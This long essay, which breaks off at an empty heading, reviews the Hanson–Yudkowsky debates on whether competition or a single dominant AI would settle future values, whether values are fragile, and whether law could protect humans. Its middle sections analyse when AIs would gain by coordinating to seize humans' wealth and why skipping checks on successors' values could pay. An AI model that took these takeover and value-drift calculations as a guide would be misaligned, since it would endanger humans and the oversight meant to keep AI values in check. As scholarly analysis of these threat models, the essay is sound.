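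After 100 generations, the expected size of the lineage is about 53 billion times its starting size, but its typical size is about one eight-billionth of its starting size. A lineage must double at least 70 times to avoid shrinking overall, and only about one in 40 does. Most of the expected size comes from lineages that double at least 92 times, which fewer than one in a trillion do.

Logarithms pick out the typical result because they turn multiplication into addition. If r₁, r₂, … are the growth factors in successive generations, the logarithm of the final size is the logarithm of the starting size plus ln r₁ + ln r₂ + …, and the average of many independent terms settles close to its expected value. The gamble's expected logarithm is 0.6 ln 2 + 0.4 ln 0.2, or about −0.23, which is worse than the ln 1 = 0 from declining. A creature that follows this rule would still gamble if it could stake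 only part of its resources. It would stake 35% of them each time and typically grow by about 5% per generation.

Sinn (2003), in *Weber's Law and the Biological Evolution of Risk Preferences*, proved that a population that always picks the option with the highest expected logarithm of offspring eventually crowds out the rest. He compared such a population, A, with a population B whose expected logarithm is lower by at least some fixed amount in every generation. The expected gap between the logarithms of their sizes grows in proportion to the number of generations, while the random variation in the gap grows only with the square root of that number. The chance that B is more than any given fraction of A's size therefore falls towards zero. This is true even if B always picks the option with the highest expected number of offspring, and so has the larger expected population.

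Sinn's theorem assumes that luck is the same for every member of a population within a generation and independent from one generation to the next. It also excludes options that risk wiping out the population. Sinn treated extinction separately and showed that a lineage that faces a fixed chance of extinction in every generation almost certainly dies out eventually, no matter how fast it grows.

Hanson added his own argument about a creature that cares only about its lineage's share of the universe in a trillion years. He claimed that the creature would treat each short step almost logarithmically for a wide range of attitudes to that final share, including simply wanting the highest expected share. In a comment on *Evolved Desires*, Wei gave a counterexample in which a creature chooses, in each of 3,000 generations, between 100 offspring for certain and an even chance of 1 or 1,000. The logarithmic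 rule picks the certain 100, because its score in base 10 is 2 and the gamble's average score is 1.5. But the gamble multiplies the expected population by about 500 each generation and the safe option by only 100, so a creature that wants the highest expected final number should gamble every time.

Wei was right, and the problem isn't limited to reckless creatures. A creature whose final utility is the square root of its numbers would also accept the 60–40 gamble in every generation, however many were left. The objection doesn't refute Sinn's theorem, which is about which creatures will probably be around, not what a far-sighted creature ought to choose.

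The contrast between shared and individual risk has held up fairly well. *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) describes a 2013 model in which the contrast disappears because births and deaths happen continuously at rates that don't depend on age. In later work, it generally returned once the rates varied with age, although evolution did not always favour individual risk. Oprea and Robalino also found a difference between the two in laboratory experiments, even when only the people in the room shared a risk.

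### Imitating the winners

Hanson wrote *Evolved Desires* partly to answer Shulman, who expected evolved lineages to be willing to fight for the solar system. Shulman thought such a lineage would value resources in direct proportion to how much it ended up with. A 1% chance of taking everything would then be worth as much as peacefully dividing everything equally with 99 others. A lineage that valued resources logarithmically would never accept that gamble, because it would have a 99% chance of ending with nothing, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

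Hanson argued that a battle for the solar system would be only one of many occasions in a trillion years on which a lineage might die out, so evolved creatures would have no reason to treat it differently. Shulman replied that the resources within reach are finite, which limits the number of rounds of multiplication. He also argued that intelligent creatures that directly want their lineage to succeed can see which behaviour will work best in their situation and imitate it. If the situation changes, they can switch immediately, while creatures with a built-in preference have to wait for mutation and selection. This objection applies well beyond attitudes to risk.

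Yudkowsky similarly accepted that creatures facing many multiplicative choices would act logarithmically, but said this undermined the claim that they would come to have logarithmic values. Selection needs "visible differences of behavior on which to operate," so if a creature that wants the largest total and one that wants the largest logarithm behave alike, neither has an advantage. He also doubted that every choice would be multiplicative. For example, a small lineage might sign a trustworthy contract that gave away 10% of its resources now in return for copies of itself in a billion years.

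Hanson answered that nobody had yet analysed worlds like that, and that the actual world had been pretty multiplicative so far. He then restated his fairly modest claim that nobody had proved that evolution selects for creatures who maximise their expected number of descendants. The counterexample he relied on establishes this, but it does not show that competition must change the terminal values of anyone who plans ahead.

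Shulman and Yudkowsky's argument can also apply to creatures that want something other than descendants. A lineage that wants to fill the universe with music could grow as fast as possible now and make the music later. Shulman later applied this reasoning to space colonisation, arguing that a civilisation that wants worthwhile lives could expand almost as quickly as one that wants only to expand. Selection would then barely favour one civilisation over the other.

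This works only if most of the spending can wait. If the music-lovers spend 1% of their resources on concerts in each generation and their otherwise identical rivals spend nothing, they will have 37% as much as their rivals after 100 generations and about 0.004% as much after 1,000. If the race ends, because the reachable universe is full or the competitors make a binding peace, the music-lovers can save until then. If it never ends, they never get to spend on concerts, and an observer couldn't tell them from creatures that care only about growth.

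Imitation also leaves a lineage's values open to copying errors. If a love of music has no effect on behaviour, selection won't remove it or correct errors in copying it. Small errors would not make the lineage less competitive, so they could build up for as long as the wait lasted. The lineage would need a reliable way to preserve its goals, which is the problem MIRI tried to solve with tiling agents. The strongest objection to Hanson therefore applies best to agents that already have much of the stability Yudkowsky predicted. It applies less well to ems, who would start with human minds and no guarantee of stable goals.

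### From patient ems to descendants who want descendants

In *Evolved Preferences*, a post to an email list, Hanson (1997) first asked whether our descendants would want what we want. He drew on a 1992 paper by the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley, who had found that asexual reproduction selects for investors with logarithmic utility, as much patience as possible and the most accurate beliefs. He thought that as people found ways to pass on information without sex, the longer outlook of asexual reproduction should win. He predicted a future of "very patient risk-averse asexual Bayesians" and contrasted them with the impatient, optimistic young men who dominate science fiction. Later the same day he added that the risk aversion should apply to risks shared across a population, such as war or plague, and hardly at all to individual ones.

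Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* forecasts a society of ems. Because copies are cheap, wages fall close to the cost of running an em, and most ems are copies of the thousand or so most productive people. Hanson expected these ems to work most of the time and to have values more like those of farmers than foragers. Many would be "spurs", copies that do a few hours' work and then end or retire. He thought ems might regard the end of a spur less as a death than as something they would not remember. The book thus returns to the 2008 example and explains it by both adjustment, as ems compare ending with forgetting, and selection by employers.

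*The Age of Em* makes Hanson's forecast look less radical in the short run. He started from known human minds, applied ordinary social science to them and predicted values that many past societies would have recognised. But he expected the era of ems (brain emulations) to last only a year or two of calendar time, and did not claim to know what would follow it.

In a 2018 post on value drift, Hanson wrote that human values had kept drifting and that, since the drift looked like a random walk, he saw no obvious limit to it. In the discussion he said he didn't see why new AIs with new values were a bigger problem than new humans with new values. One difference is that every human child starts with much the same inherited nature, which may stop human values from drifting too far. AIs don't share that nature unless, like ems, they begin as copies of people.

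Three years later, Hanson made a quite different prediction in *On Evolved Values* (2021). He argued that humans want descendants only indirectly, through many habits and desires they understand poorly. With enough further evolution, he expected our descendants, biological or artificial, to know plainly that they value having more descendants. He reasoned that a simple, abstract goal would help them more in varied and changing surroundings than a set of desires suited to one place. He called this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knew.

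Robson and Robalino's review gives a reason to take the prediction seriously, though it is about human ancestors. They asked why animals want food and sex instead of simply wanting offspring, and answered that one parent has too few offspring to learn from. In their example, one option produces two offspring two-thirds of the time and one otherwise, and a second option has the odds reversed. A creature that tries each option once and follows the better result, guessing if they tie, chooses the wrong one a third of the time, whereas a creature born with a taste for the better option always chooses correctly. An em lineage could test each option on a thousand copies and almost never be wrong, so it would have much less need for built-in tastes.

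Hanson thought that changing the rules of society would make little difference. If mobs punish anyone who breaks their norms, selection will favour people who please mobs. If a world government decides who may reproduce, selection will favour people who are good at influencing governments. An idea can spread for a time without helping its carriers. Hanson's example was someone whose actions spread the use of the colour purple. If using purple does not help that person's other habits and traits to reproduce, those habits and traits will decline, and eventually the use of purple will too.

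In this forecast, competition eventually settles our descendants' values instead of changing them forever. Their tastes and alliances would keep changing as they found new ways to have descendants, but what they wanted for its own sake would become fixed. Hanson added the same evening that there might be many stable outcomes, some of which also served other values, and that a society could drift from one to another. The only escape he saw was for a strong government of the whole civilisation to stop evolution or slow it to a crawl. He thought this wasn't worth it, because such a civilisation would risk slowly rotting.

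### When selection is too weak

Hanson now worries about the opposite problem, that human culture faces too little competition and its values are drifting as a result. He uses *cultural drift* to mean change in shared norms that selection no longer corrects. In *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, he explained that this new subject had required a new method. Economists usually assume that people choose whatever best serves their goals. Students of cultural evolution instead assume that people inherit values and norms from others, using a few simple biases to pick whom to copy, and that selection then acts on the results.

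Hanson argued in *Our Big Oops* that this process keeps a culture adaptive only if there is enough variety among cultures, and enough selection between them, to make up for how fast the environment changes and how fast norms drift on their own. "Adaptive" here means only that a culture's members and habits last and multiply. He thought the balance was good three hundred years ago, when the world's population doubled about once every thousand years and there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures that disliked change. War, famine and disease often destroyed cultures that became maladaptive, and their neighbours replaced them.

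Since then all four conditions have worsened. The world economy now doubles in less than twenty years. The peasant cultures merged into a few hundred national ones, and then into what Hanson regards as a single culture of the world's elites. Peace, health and wealth mean that cultures hardly ever die, while admired activists push for changes that have little to do with survival. Hanson made an exception for technology and business practices, which one firm can change by itself and which still improve quickly. He saw the problem in norms that nobody can easily change alone. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a summary of his 2024 talk at the forecasting conference Manifest, reports the biological comparison behind this view, which is that evolution between species matters more than evolution within them, and humanity has been losing its cultural species.

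Hanson's main evidence is falling fertility, though he also suspects drift in mental illness, drug addiction, regulation, and spending on education and medicine. Fertility is the strongest case because it directly affects how many descendants a culture has. The others are harder to judge because a society might spend heavily on medicine, for example, simply because it is rich and its people want to live longer, which would be adjustment rather than drift. Some of what he calls drift may also be another kind of selection. People learn from friends and authorities as well as parents, so a norm that spreads easily can gain converts faster than low fertility reduces its followers. Hanson would presumably reply, as he did about purple, that such a norm cannot spread forever if its carriers are disappearing. But it could still shape values for centuries.

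Hanson expects selection to return eventually. Insular religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim have been doubling every twenty years. At that rate, a group would double 15 times in three centuries, growing about 33,000-fold. He thinks groups like these will come to dominate the world, become rich and peaceful in turn, and begin to drift again. The projection relies on the strong assumption that they will keep both their birth rates and most of their children as they grow from small minorities into majorities.

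Hanson was still writing mainly about this in the autumn of 2026. One of his September posts is titled "Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift", and in October he warned that civilisations may keep rising and falling unless people find ways to drive adaptation other than mass death and fragmentation.

The theory also changed what Hanson expected from AIs and ems. In 2008 he saw their arrival as the next step in a competition that had never stopped, but *Our Big Oops* lists it among several things that might restart a competition that has nearly stopped. He still expected large numbers of ems or human-level AIs to earn barely enough to keep running, which would put them under intense pressure. But he thought they would add to cultural selection only if they were free to develop their own cultures independently of human ones.

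## Whether changed values would be a loss

Hanson's forecast could be correct and still describe a catastrophe. Yudkowsky raised this in his comments on "Two Visions of Heritage", reprinted in his and Hanson's book. He noticed that Hanson didn't seem very upset about values changing, and asked whether there was any change Hanson would refuse to accept. Yudkowsky wrote that if very few future agents share your utility function, you would naively expect the future to be worth very little to you. Hanson could escape this conclusion only if some good things would come about even though almost nobody wanted them for their own sake, and Yudkowsky asked what those things were. If there were none, people should take almost any risk to prevent the future Hanson had sketched.

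Hanson replied that he was describing the universe as it is, but that did not settle whether changed values would be a loss. His one example was ems who hardly mind dying, which didn't seem terrible to him. This is an easy case, because such an em could still love its friends and enjoy music, so nearly everything Yudkowsky cared about could survive. Hanson did not say which changes he would find unacceptable.

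A forecaster can legitimately predict things he dislikes, and Yudkowsky's question does not show that Hanson's forecast is wrong. But Hanson has not always limited himself to forecasting. A critic of *The Age of Em*, writing at Econlib, complained that Hanson routinely makes the age of em sound attractive, insists when someone objects that he is only describing it, and returns to advocating it a few days later.

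### Why losing one value might ruin the rest

Seven weeks after that exchange, on 29 January 2009, Yudkowsky posted *Value is Fragile*. He argued that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals inherited reliably and in detail from human morals and "metamorals" (roughly, the standards people use to criticise and revise their morals). He thought a full defence would mean revisiting three quarters of his Overcoming Bias posts, so the essay consists mostly of examples.

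Yudkowsky began with the objection that this view is provincial, because a galaxy of strange creatures could find value in their own goals. He answered that he would be delighted by a civilisation whose pleasures and life stories he could never understand, but he thought one would exist only if somebody wanted variety, discovery and conscious enjoyment enough to bring them about. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips has no reason to produce any of these.

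He then imagined minds that had almost all human values but lacked one. A mind that lacked boredom might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. Another might want the feelings people enjoy without caring whether they were about anything real, so it would feel that it had helped a friend when it had no friends. A third might make real discoveries but have no experiences, so nobody would enjoy the discoveries. Yudkowsky was less sure that the third mind was possible, because consciousness still confused him.

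The examples make sense if some values multiply the worth of others instead of adding to it. If a future's worth is the sum of ten equal parts, reducing one part to zero removes a tenth of the total, but if it is the product of those parts, nothing is left. Yudkowsky thought that more than one omission could be fatal, though not that every omission would be. A powerful optimiser makes such omissions worse, because it will give up any amount of something its goal leaves out for the slightest gain in something its goal includes.

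One might expect any intelligent mind to get bored. Yudkowsky thought it would only explore for as long as exploring paid. Suppose a mind will have N experiences, each new one has a score drawn evenly from 0 to 1, and the mind wants the highest total. It plans to try k new experiences and then repeat the best of them. The best of k averages k/(k + 1), so the expected total is

k/2 + (N − k) × k/(k + 1),

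which is highest when k is about √(2N). Out of a million experiences, the mind tries about 1,400 and spends the other 998,600 repeating its favourite. The longer it expects to live, the smaller the fraction of its life it spends on anything new.

The mind also would not notice its mistake and repair itself, because it would judge any repair by the values it already had. Yudkowsky thought that improving human morals, rather than just changing them, required a standard of improvement, and that this standard existed only in human brains.

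Hanson was not persuaded. In the LessWrong discussion of the essay, headed *What is human morals and metamorals?*, he asked whether the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values. Yudkowsky replied that he had called this a "moral miracle", though it wasn't really one. People judge the path evolution took by the values it gave them, so the path looks fortunate to them. This explains the apparent luck, but not how much other minds would have in common with us. Another comment gave rough odds that an evolved alien species would very probably have something like pleasure and pain, might well have a human sort of boredom, and probably wouldn't have a sense of humour. For a paperclip maximiser that began as self-improving code, the odds were medium for pleasure and pain and low for the other two. Hanson's ems would presumably have more in common with us than either.

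Another objection in the same discussion used an analogy with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue judged positions with a function of about 8,000 parts. If someone deleted all of them, engineers could build an equally good replacement knowing only that the aim was to win. On this view, human values may likewise be only a means to reproduction, and our descendants could rebuild whatever they needed. Another commenter answered that if Deep Blue had taken joy in those 8,000 parts, whether or not they won games, losing them would have been a horrible disaster for it. This reply seems right, and it makes the future Hanson later predicted, in which our descendants plainly want descendants, look much worse. They could keep everything that helps them multiply and lose most of what people enjoy.

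The boredom example is weaker in Hanson's world than in Yudkowsky's. The mind in the calculation repeats itself because nothing around it changes. If rivals keep inventing things, the best choice may change from year to year, and a mind that stops exploring will fall behind. Competition would preserve a great deal of curiosity, though perhaps only as a means of staying ahead. That probably would not satisfy Yudkowsky, who wanted novelty that somebody enjoys.

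Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against treating every future as either close to the best possible or close to worthless, partly because different groups may divide the future's resources among themselves. If a tenth of those resources went to people with values like ours, that tenth could be wonderful whatever happened to the rest. A single optimiser with a missing value would leave no such share, so Yudkowsky's argument is strongest when there is only one power, as he expected.

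### Law in place of shared values

Hanson thought people who worried about the values of future machines were mostly worrying about the wrong thing. In "Prefer Law to Values", from October 2009, he described asking his law and economics students what sort of robots they would like. Most wanted them weak, stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. When he asked what would happen if he became a robot, they said he should lose all human privileges. At a workshop after that year's Singularity Summit, about two dozen experts were happier than the students with impressive robots, but mostly agreed that it was very important for robots to have the right values.

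Hanson compared this to emigrating. If you had to leave your country, you would choose a new one by whether you could find work, whether the things you liked were cheap, and whether anyone was likely to rob or kill you, not by how its people answered the World Values Survey. He thought the same considerations applied to robots about as capable as people. Once robots far surpassed us, we would be more like people retiring abroad, with few skills to offer but some savings. If the robots kept the peace with us using the same law they used among themselves, we could live comfortably at the edge of a world we didn't understand.

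Hanson had already put forward the legal idea in "Wrapping Up", from December 2008. He wrote that he raised his own children because they shared his values, but taught other people's because he was paid to. People let their neighbours keep dangerous dogs if the owners can pay for any harm, and he suggested that AI developers should likewise have to show, perhaps through insurance, that they could pay for plausible damage. This would give developers and their insurers a reason to test for it. He thought ems would refrain from exterminating humans mainly because doing so would threaten the institutions that kept the peace among ems.

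Yudkowsky replied that Hanson had left out a key weak point, which is that it is easier to argue that no AI will race ahead of the other AIs than that AIs as a group won't race ahead of humans. He argued that by the AIs' standards humans would be as slow as statues, defenceless and unproductive, so excluding them from the system would be "a trivial coordination problem" with a large benefit to every AI. He also doubted that self-interest held the human economy together. He thought people keep agreements partly out of a sense of honour, and that without it the police would shoot travellers and loot the bodies instead of stopping buses for bribes.

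Hanson answered that most economists would disagree. He argued that selfish people would need more policing in their local dealings, where our evolved feelings help, but that large-scale cooperation would be just as easy because it depends on institutions. AIs would need those institutions too, and would find it hard to coordinate on killing the humans while keeping the institutions intact. He also asked why anyone should assume that an AI was truly selfish just because nobody had explicitly designed it to be friendly.

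Yudkowsky then clarified that his remark about selfishness applied to humans, who can't watch everyone who might betray them. He said AIs could monitor all their investments at once and read the source code of their advisers. He expected them to cooperate very well, which was why he feared them even if no single AI took over.

A small calculation shows what they disagreed about. Suppose humans own a share h of the world's wealth and AIs own the rest. If the AIs take it, they gain h, but there is a probability p that the seizure wrecks the institutions that protect them from one another, which would cost them a share L. Taking it pays only if

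h > p × L.

If p is 1% and L is 20% of everything, p × L is 0.2%, so humans would be safe if they owned 0.1% of the world but not if they owned 10%. Hanson's case depends on p being fairly high. Any AI slower than the leaders might wonder whether it would be next, and would have reason to defend humans' rights as a precedent. Yudkowsky thought that AIs able to read one another's code could agree to exclude only humans, which would make p tiny.

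The calculation fits Hanson's picture of people living on a very small share of a very rich economy, but it makes the transition look dangerous, because people own almost everything today. He seems to have partly accepted this. In "Two Visions of Heritage" he said that future societies would not enforce property rights that gave most income to a few ancients, although they would probably enforce limited rights to things like land or sunlight. Yudkowsky asked him to explain, step by step, how a poor majority of AIs would replace such a system and what they would be thinking as they did it. Hanson said he would consider writing a post about it. The question matters because if AIs could cancel most of the old property rights without falling into war, they would have shown that they could change the rules at humans' expense and keep their institutions. It is less clear what would then protect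 the rights humans had left.

Law also addresses only part of Yudkowsky's question. Even if it protected every living person permanently, others would own nearly all of the universe, and whether their share contained anything worthwhile would still depend on what they wanted.

### Hanson's charge that the argument condemns all descendants

By 2012 Hanson was replying more aggressively that fear of AI is mostly the old fear of one's descendants. He made this argument in a short response to a book chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, which LessWrong later reprinted as *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion"*. Hanson quoted their warning that machines would outclass us and might destroy what we value, replaced the machines with "descendants", and argued that the passage made just as much sense. He also argued that values have changed faster as technology has sped up,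 while lifespans have stayed the same or grown, so older people now live to see more changes they dislike and are weaker than the young people making them.

He called people who would hold back progress until they could control all future values "value totalitarians". He wrote that parents do teach their children values, but that most of us are revolted when children are so thoroughly brainwashed that they can no longer question what they were taught. He was also wary of the power needed to stop every other team, but he admitted that the option deserved consideration.

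One reply to the reprint was that calling AIs our descendants proves nothing. You can call a computer virus or a design for a nuclear weapon your child, but you wouldn't owe it the freedom you owe your children. Somebody has to show that AIs resemble descendants in the ways that matter. The brainwashing charge also seems to apply however an AI is built, because its builders' choices determine its values, and choosing carelessly doesn't make it any freer.

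Hanson returned to the argument when Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) summarised their case in two parts. First, even if we know how evolution or training shaped a mind, we can predict little about what it will want in new conditions. Nobody would have guessed that humans would come to like ice cream, the calorie-free sweetener sucralose, or sex with contraception. So we can't predict what today's AIs will want once they are powerful, and most of the things they might want would involve killing us. Second, few possible minds feel joy or contain anything else of value, so training is unlikely to produce one that does.

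Hanson thought this argument proved far too much, because it implied that any descendants who differ from us through selection or training would also be joyless and kill everyone weaker than themselves. It would let you divide the people of the future into a small "us" and a big "them" along any line and conclude that "they" must never exist. He doubted that joy was rare, that an AI's past training told us nothing about what it would later want, and that people could influence AIs only at the start. He thought there might be a long period in which people watched what AIs did and rewarded the behaviour they liked.

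Hanson's summary is harsher than the passages he quoted. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that a machine could feel joy and marvel at the universe if its makers carefully crafted it to. A commenter on *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* made a similar point about car engines. Most ways of banging iron together don't make an engine, and random changes to an engine's blueprint will soon stop it from running, but an engineer who understands the engine can change it safely. On this view, good things reach the future because creatures who love fun deliberately make others who do.

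This narrows the argument from all change to change that nobody directs, but the argument still applies to human history. In another conversation, Hanson pointed out that arguments have seldom changed people's values, which mostly shift as the world around them changes. If so, human values have changed for thousands of years without anyone directing them, and most of us would say they are still good. Either value is less fragile than Yudkowsky thought, or something has limited how far human values drift, and that limit might not hold for AIs.

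### How AIs might differ from our children

In a recorded conversation from 2023, the AI researcher Katja Grace suggested to Hanson that people's instrumental values change a great deal, while a core that includes happiness has stayed much the same, perhaps because we are all the same kind of animal. Hanson answered that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do, and that anthropology shows how varied human values can be. Both remarks are given here as the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrased them in *Tales from the Drift Wars*.

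Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, took Grace's side in a later conversation in the series. He thought an average person from ancient Greece or Egypt would see a lot of good in our world once the shock wore off. He himself would be mostly fine with a galaxy run on the values of China in 2000 BC. Hanson listed things the ancients would hate, including our neglect of their gods, our promiscuity and our lack of respect for elders.

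Approval of our health and wealth is weaker evidence than it looks. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* notes that people with very different moral views agree that such goods are valuable because they are useful for almost any purpose. An ancient Egyptian might admire our medicine and still be appalled by what we do with the extra years it gives us. Mowshowitz's willingness to hand the galaxy to people from 2000 BC is better evidence because it concerns what they would do with power. However, it is only one person's judgment.

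Even a weak anchor makes a large difference over time. Suppose culture pushes values a random distance, typically σ, in each generation, but human nature also pulls them back by a tenth of their distance from the centre. Their typical distance from the centre levels off at σ/√(1 − 0.9²), or about 2.3σ. Without the pull, it reaches 10σ after 100 generations and 100σ after 10,000. Two societies could therefore look very different to an anthropologist and still both be held near the same centre. This is a serious problem for Hanson's comparison, because all the variety he points to comes from creatures with the anchor.

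This problem is less serious for Hanson's longer view. People may eventually edit their genes, or become ems (brain emulations) and edit those, and they would then lose the genetic limit on how far their values can change, even if they never built AI. In a note added to his review, Hanson also suspected that Yudkowsky and Soares think little of human value change because they see culture as minor compared with DNA. He may be right about their view, but they would have a point about how far human values can change.

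AIs might also start with values further from ours. Someone replying to the 2012 comment joked that past generations had quarrelled over relatively trivial matters, such as which god to believe in and whom to kill, whereas an AI might want to turn the Earth and everyone on it into computing hardware. Hanson told Grace that this was unlikely because, to sell AIs, companies have to make them act as though they share our values, much as we press children to behave until the values become their own. When he said that ChatGPT cares about Star Trek versus Star Wars because we made it care, Grace replied that it could briefly pretend to care.

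They had the same difficulty with consciousness. Grace said she would dislike a world in which a number in a ledger kept growing and nobody experienced anything. Hanson proposed adding an "experience" module to every AI, since customers would want one. He guessed that people would pay at least 5% more for a cook or chauffeur who really had experiences, while Grace thought they might prefer one who didn't. Hanson also said that nobody would ever see physical proof of consciousness. If so, customers can pay only for the appearance of consciousness, and his proposal works only if real consciousness is the cheapest way to produce that appearance.

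How well training predicts what an AI will want depends partly on how much detail one needs. Under a repost of Hanson's review in January 2026, Falk Lieder argued that the book's examples were predictable after all. He reasoned that evolution gave us limited detectors for useful things like sugar, and that these also respond to sufficiently similar things that did not exist when they evolved. Erich Grunewald answered that this might cover ice cream but not poetry, monasteries or chess. A developer could use Lieder's account to expect some mismatch, but not to predict which one. In the same discussion, Vasco Grilo quoted the philosopher Maarten Boudry's comparison with dogs, which are friendly because breeders have kept choosing friendly ones. Dogs illustrate the long period of influence that Hanson had in mind, but also its limit, because breeders can keep choosing only while they control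 which dogs reproduce.

The last difference is speed. In his 2025 review, Hanson said he didn't see why he should care about clock time rather than the number of events that the main creatures live through. If AIs think a thousand times faster than we do, they live through a thousand years of history in one year, and a great change in values over that period might be ordinary. But for a person alive at the time, it would still be one year. Hanson himself argued in 2012 that conflict between generations gets worse when more change fits into one lifetime. By that argument, clock time matters a great deal to the people still alive. They would face all those changes within a year, with no time to adjust and little power to object.

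### The cost of keeping values as they are

Grace asked Hanson what he wanted. He returned to his fear that a civilisation which coordinates to stop change will slowly rot. He called such a civilisation "quiet" because it would never leave the solar system. The alternative was to send out colonists who could no longer be controlled, and whose descendants would fill the nearest million galaxies over the next billion years. He preferred this even though those descendants would be very weird by our standards and have very different values. He therefore answered Yudkowsky's 2008 question, or at least stated a preference, rather than only describing the universe as it is.

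Hanson defended it partly by asking how anyone could say what must be preserved. You might not mind if a particular song disappeared as long as people still liked hip hop, or if hip hop disappeared as long as they liked music, or even if music disappeared as long as they had something equally difficult and expressive. Hanson saw no principle for deciding where to stop. Grace answered that you have a reason to preserve whatever you do value. That seems enough to justify caring, but it doesn't tell anyone how specific the written goal should be, and someone would have to know that to meet Yudkowsky's requirement of detailed inheritance.

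Hanson also thought it unfair to deny our descendants the choices our ancestors left to us. He imagined people in 1960 deciding what all future computers could be like, or spending twenty years thinking about computers before building any. He said they would probably have learned little, because some things can be understood only by doing them. This is a reasonable objection to planning everything in advance, but the computers of 1960 could not stop people from correcting a mistake, as an advanced AI might.

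When Grace suggested merely delaying change to gain more control over it, Hanson doubted that a delay would make any difference in the long run. But a thousand years would be only a millionth of the billion years he wanted to fill, so even a small chance of learning to recognise good changes might be worth the wait. The harder problem, which Hanson raised in 2012, is that someone would have to stop everyone else from going ahead during the delay and then give up that power afterwards.

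## One leading system or many

The number of powers affects whether anyone could stop everyone else from going ahead, and it also matters to both forecasts about values. Among many rivals, values that help their holders grow become more common. For example, calm about being switched off would spread among ems because employers would favour it. A singleton has no rivals, so it faces no such outside pressure.

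Hanson expected many leading systems whose values keep changing, and Yudkowsky expected one system whose values freeze. Each position combines two predictions, one about the number of systems and one about their values. Values could stay fixed in a world with many AIs or change under a singleton, so today's many AI developers do not by themselves support Hanson on both.

### Four combinations

| | Values stay fixed | Values keep changing |
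|---|---|---|
| **One system** | Yudkowsky's forecast: the winner of a foom keeps its values | A singleton drifts, or its own parts compete |
| **Many systems** | Each AI builds successors that share its values exactly | Hanson's forecast: competing descendants with no settled values |

A singleton's values could change if it had many parts that competed with each other. A world government has ministries, and a machine spread over several stars would have branches that waited years for each other's messages. Parts that won more resources would have more influence over the whole. The singleton could suppress this competition, but then it might slowly decay, which Hanson feared would happen to any civilisation that coordinates to stop change.

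The overall mix of values could freeze without a foom if many AIs learned to build successors that wanted exactly what they wanted, and no lineage outgrew the others. For example, AIs that cared about music and owned a tenth of the economy would go on owning about a tenth of it. Carl Shulman has argued that an AI that plans ahead can behave like its most competitive rival and pursue its own values later, which is a reason to expect equal growth.

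Exact copying is harder to count on, because checking a new design takes effort. Suppose a careful lineage uses 10% of its resources in every generation to check that its successors share its values. A careless lineage skips the check, and 5% of its successors in each generation end up with different values. After 50 generations, the careless lineage has 1/0.9^50, or about 194 times as much as the careful one. About 8% of that (0.95^50) still serves the original values, which is about 15 times what the careful lineage has.

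Even an AI that cared only about its present values might do better not to check whether its successors share them, provided that those with different values didn't turn on it. Most of its descendants would then have values that it never chose. A singleton could keep checking forever, because it would have no rival to overtake it. Fixed values are therefore more likely with one system than with many, but how much more likely depends on how much effort checking takes. If AI designs eventually stopped improving, each new AI would be a copy of an existing one, checking would take almost no effort, and many AIs could settle into fixed values too.

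A developer may run millions of copies of one model, all starting with the same values. In selection among values, those copies are more like one competitor than millions.

### Whether minds are mostly content

Hanson and Yudkowsky spent much longer debating whether one AI system or many would lead than whether those systems' values would stay stable. Hanson thought their main disagreement was about *locality*, meaning whether rapid improvement would happen inside one project or across a whole economy. In November 2008 he listed factors that make competitors more unequal, such as designs that depend on a few crucial choices, and factors that make them less unequal, such as leaks and shared standards. Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list and added some factors of his own, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement. They disagreed about which factors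 would matter most for AI because they disagreed about what minds are made of.

Hanson called a system's small modular features its *content*, and its most important and least modular features its *architecture*. Content includes facts and anything else that helps a mind direct its attention well. If minds are mostly content, projects that share it will improve together, and a project that starts from scratch on its own will fall behind. But the first project to collect a few architectural insights could leave all the others behind if those insights make an enormous difference.

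By Hanson's rough calculation, twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would improve it by a factor of 2^20, or about a million. He thought an AI would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude to go from unimportant to ruling the world, which takes over sixty doublings. Yudkowsky answered that most of this growth wouldn't happen in a single week. He imagined some years of work to reach a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of growth to reach advanced nanotechnology, and more after that. At one doubling per insight, getting from the critical point to nanotechnology would take between seven and twenty insights, far fewer than sixty. But Yudkowsky did not accept that an AI would need a new insight for each doubling once it could redesign itself.

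Hanson took some of his confidence from the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. Lenat's 1980s program Eurisko could modify itself, but it eventually stopped improving. Lenat decided that it had known too little, and he started Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Yudkowsky admired Eurisko but thought Cyc was hopeless. He proposed replacing every English word inside an AI with a random symbol and seeing what it could still do. He argued that the chess computer Deep Blue would play just as well, but Cyc would have almost nothing left. Hanson replied that a person couldn't hold a conversation either if every word they spoke or heard were scrambled.

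Hanson also compared minds to cities. New York works well because millions of people have got thousands of details right, and nobody fully understands how. If planners laid out a better-designed city in the desert, few people would move there. Yudkowsky thought intelligence was more like a car, a machine with a particular design that does a particular job.

Yudkowsky's main evidence was the difference between humans and chimpanzees. The two have almost the same brain areas, and a human brain is about four times as large, but four chimpanzees can't do the work of one person. Chimpanzees have some knowledge, such as how to fish for ants with a stick, but humans lead every branch of science. Hanson thought the decisive change was probably the ability to share culture, which let people accumulate knowledge much faster. He agreed that this was a powerful innovation but asked how many more like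 it remained to be found. Yudkowsky guessed that researchers needed about ten more major insights to build an AI, and admitted that this was one of his more intuitive judgments.

Yudkowsky also argued from the speed of computer chips, which run millions of times faster than neurons. That speed is a good reason to expect rapid change, but it gives little reason to expect one winner because, as Hanson pointed out, everyone else would have fast computers too.

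### Whether projects can share what they learn

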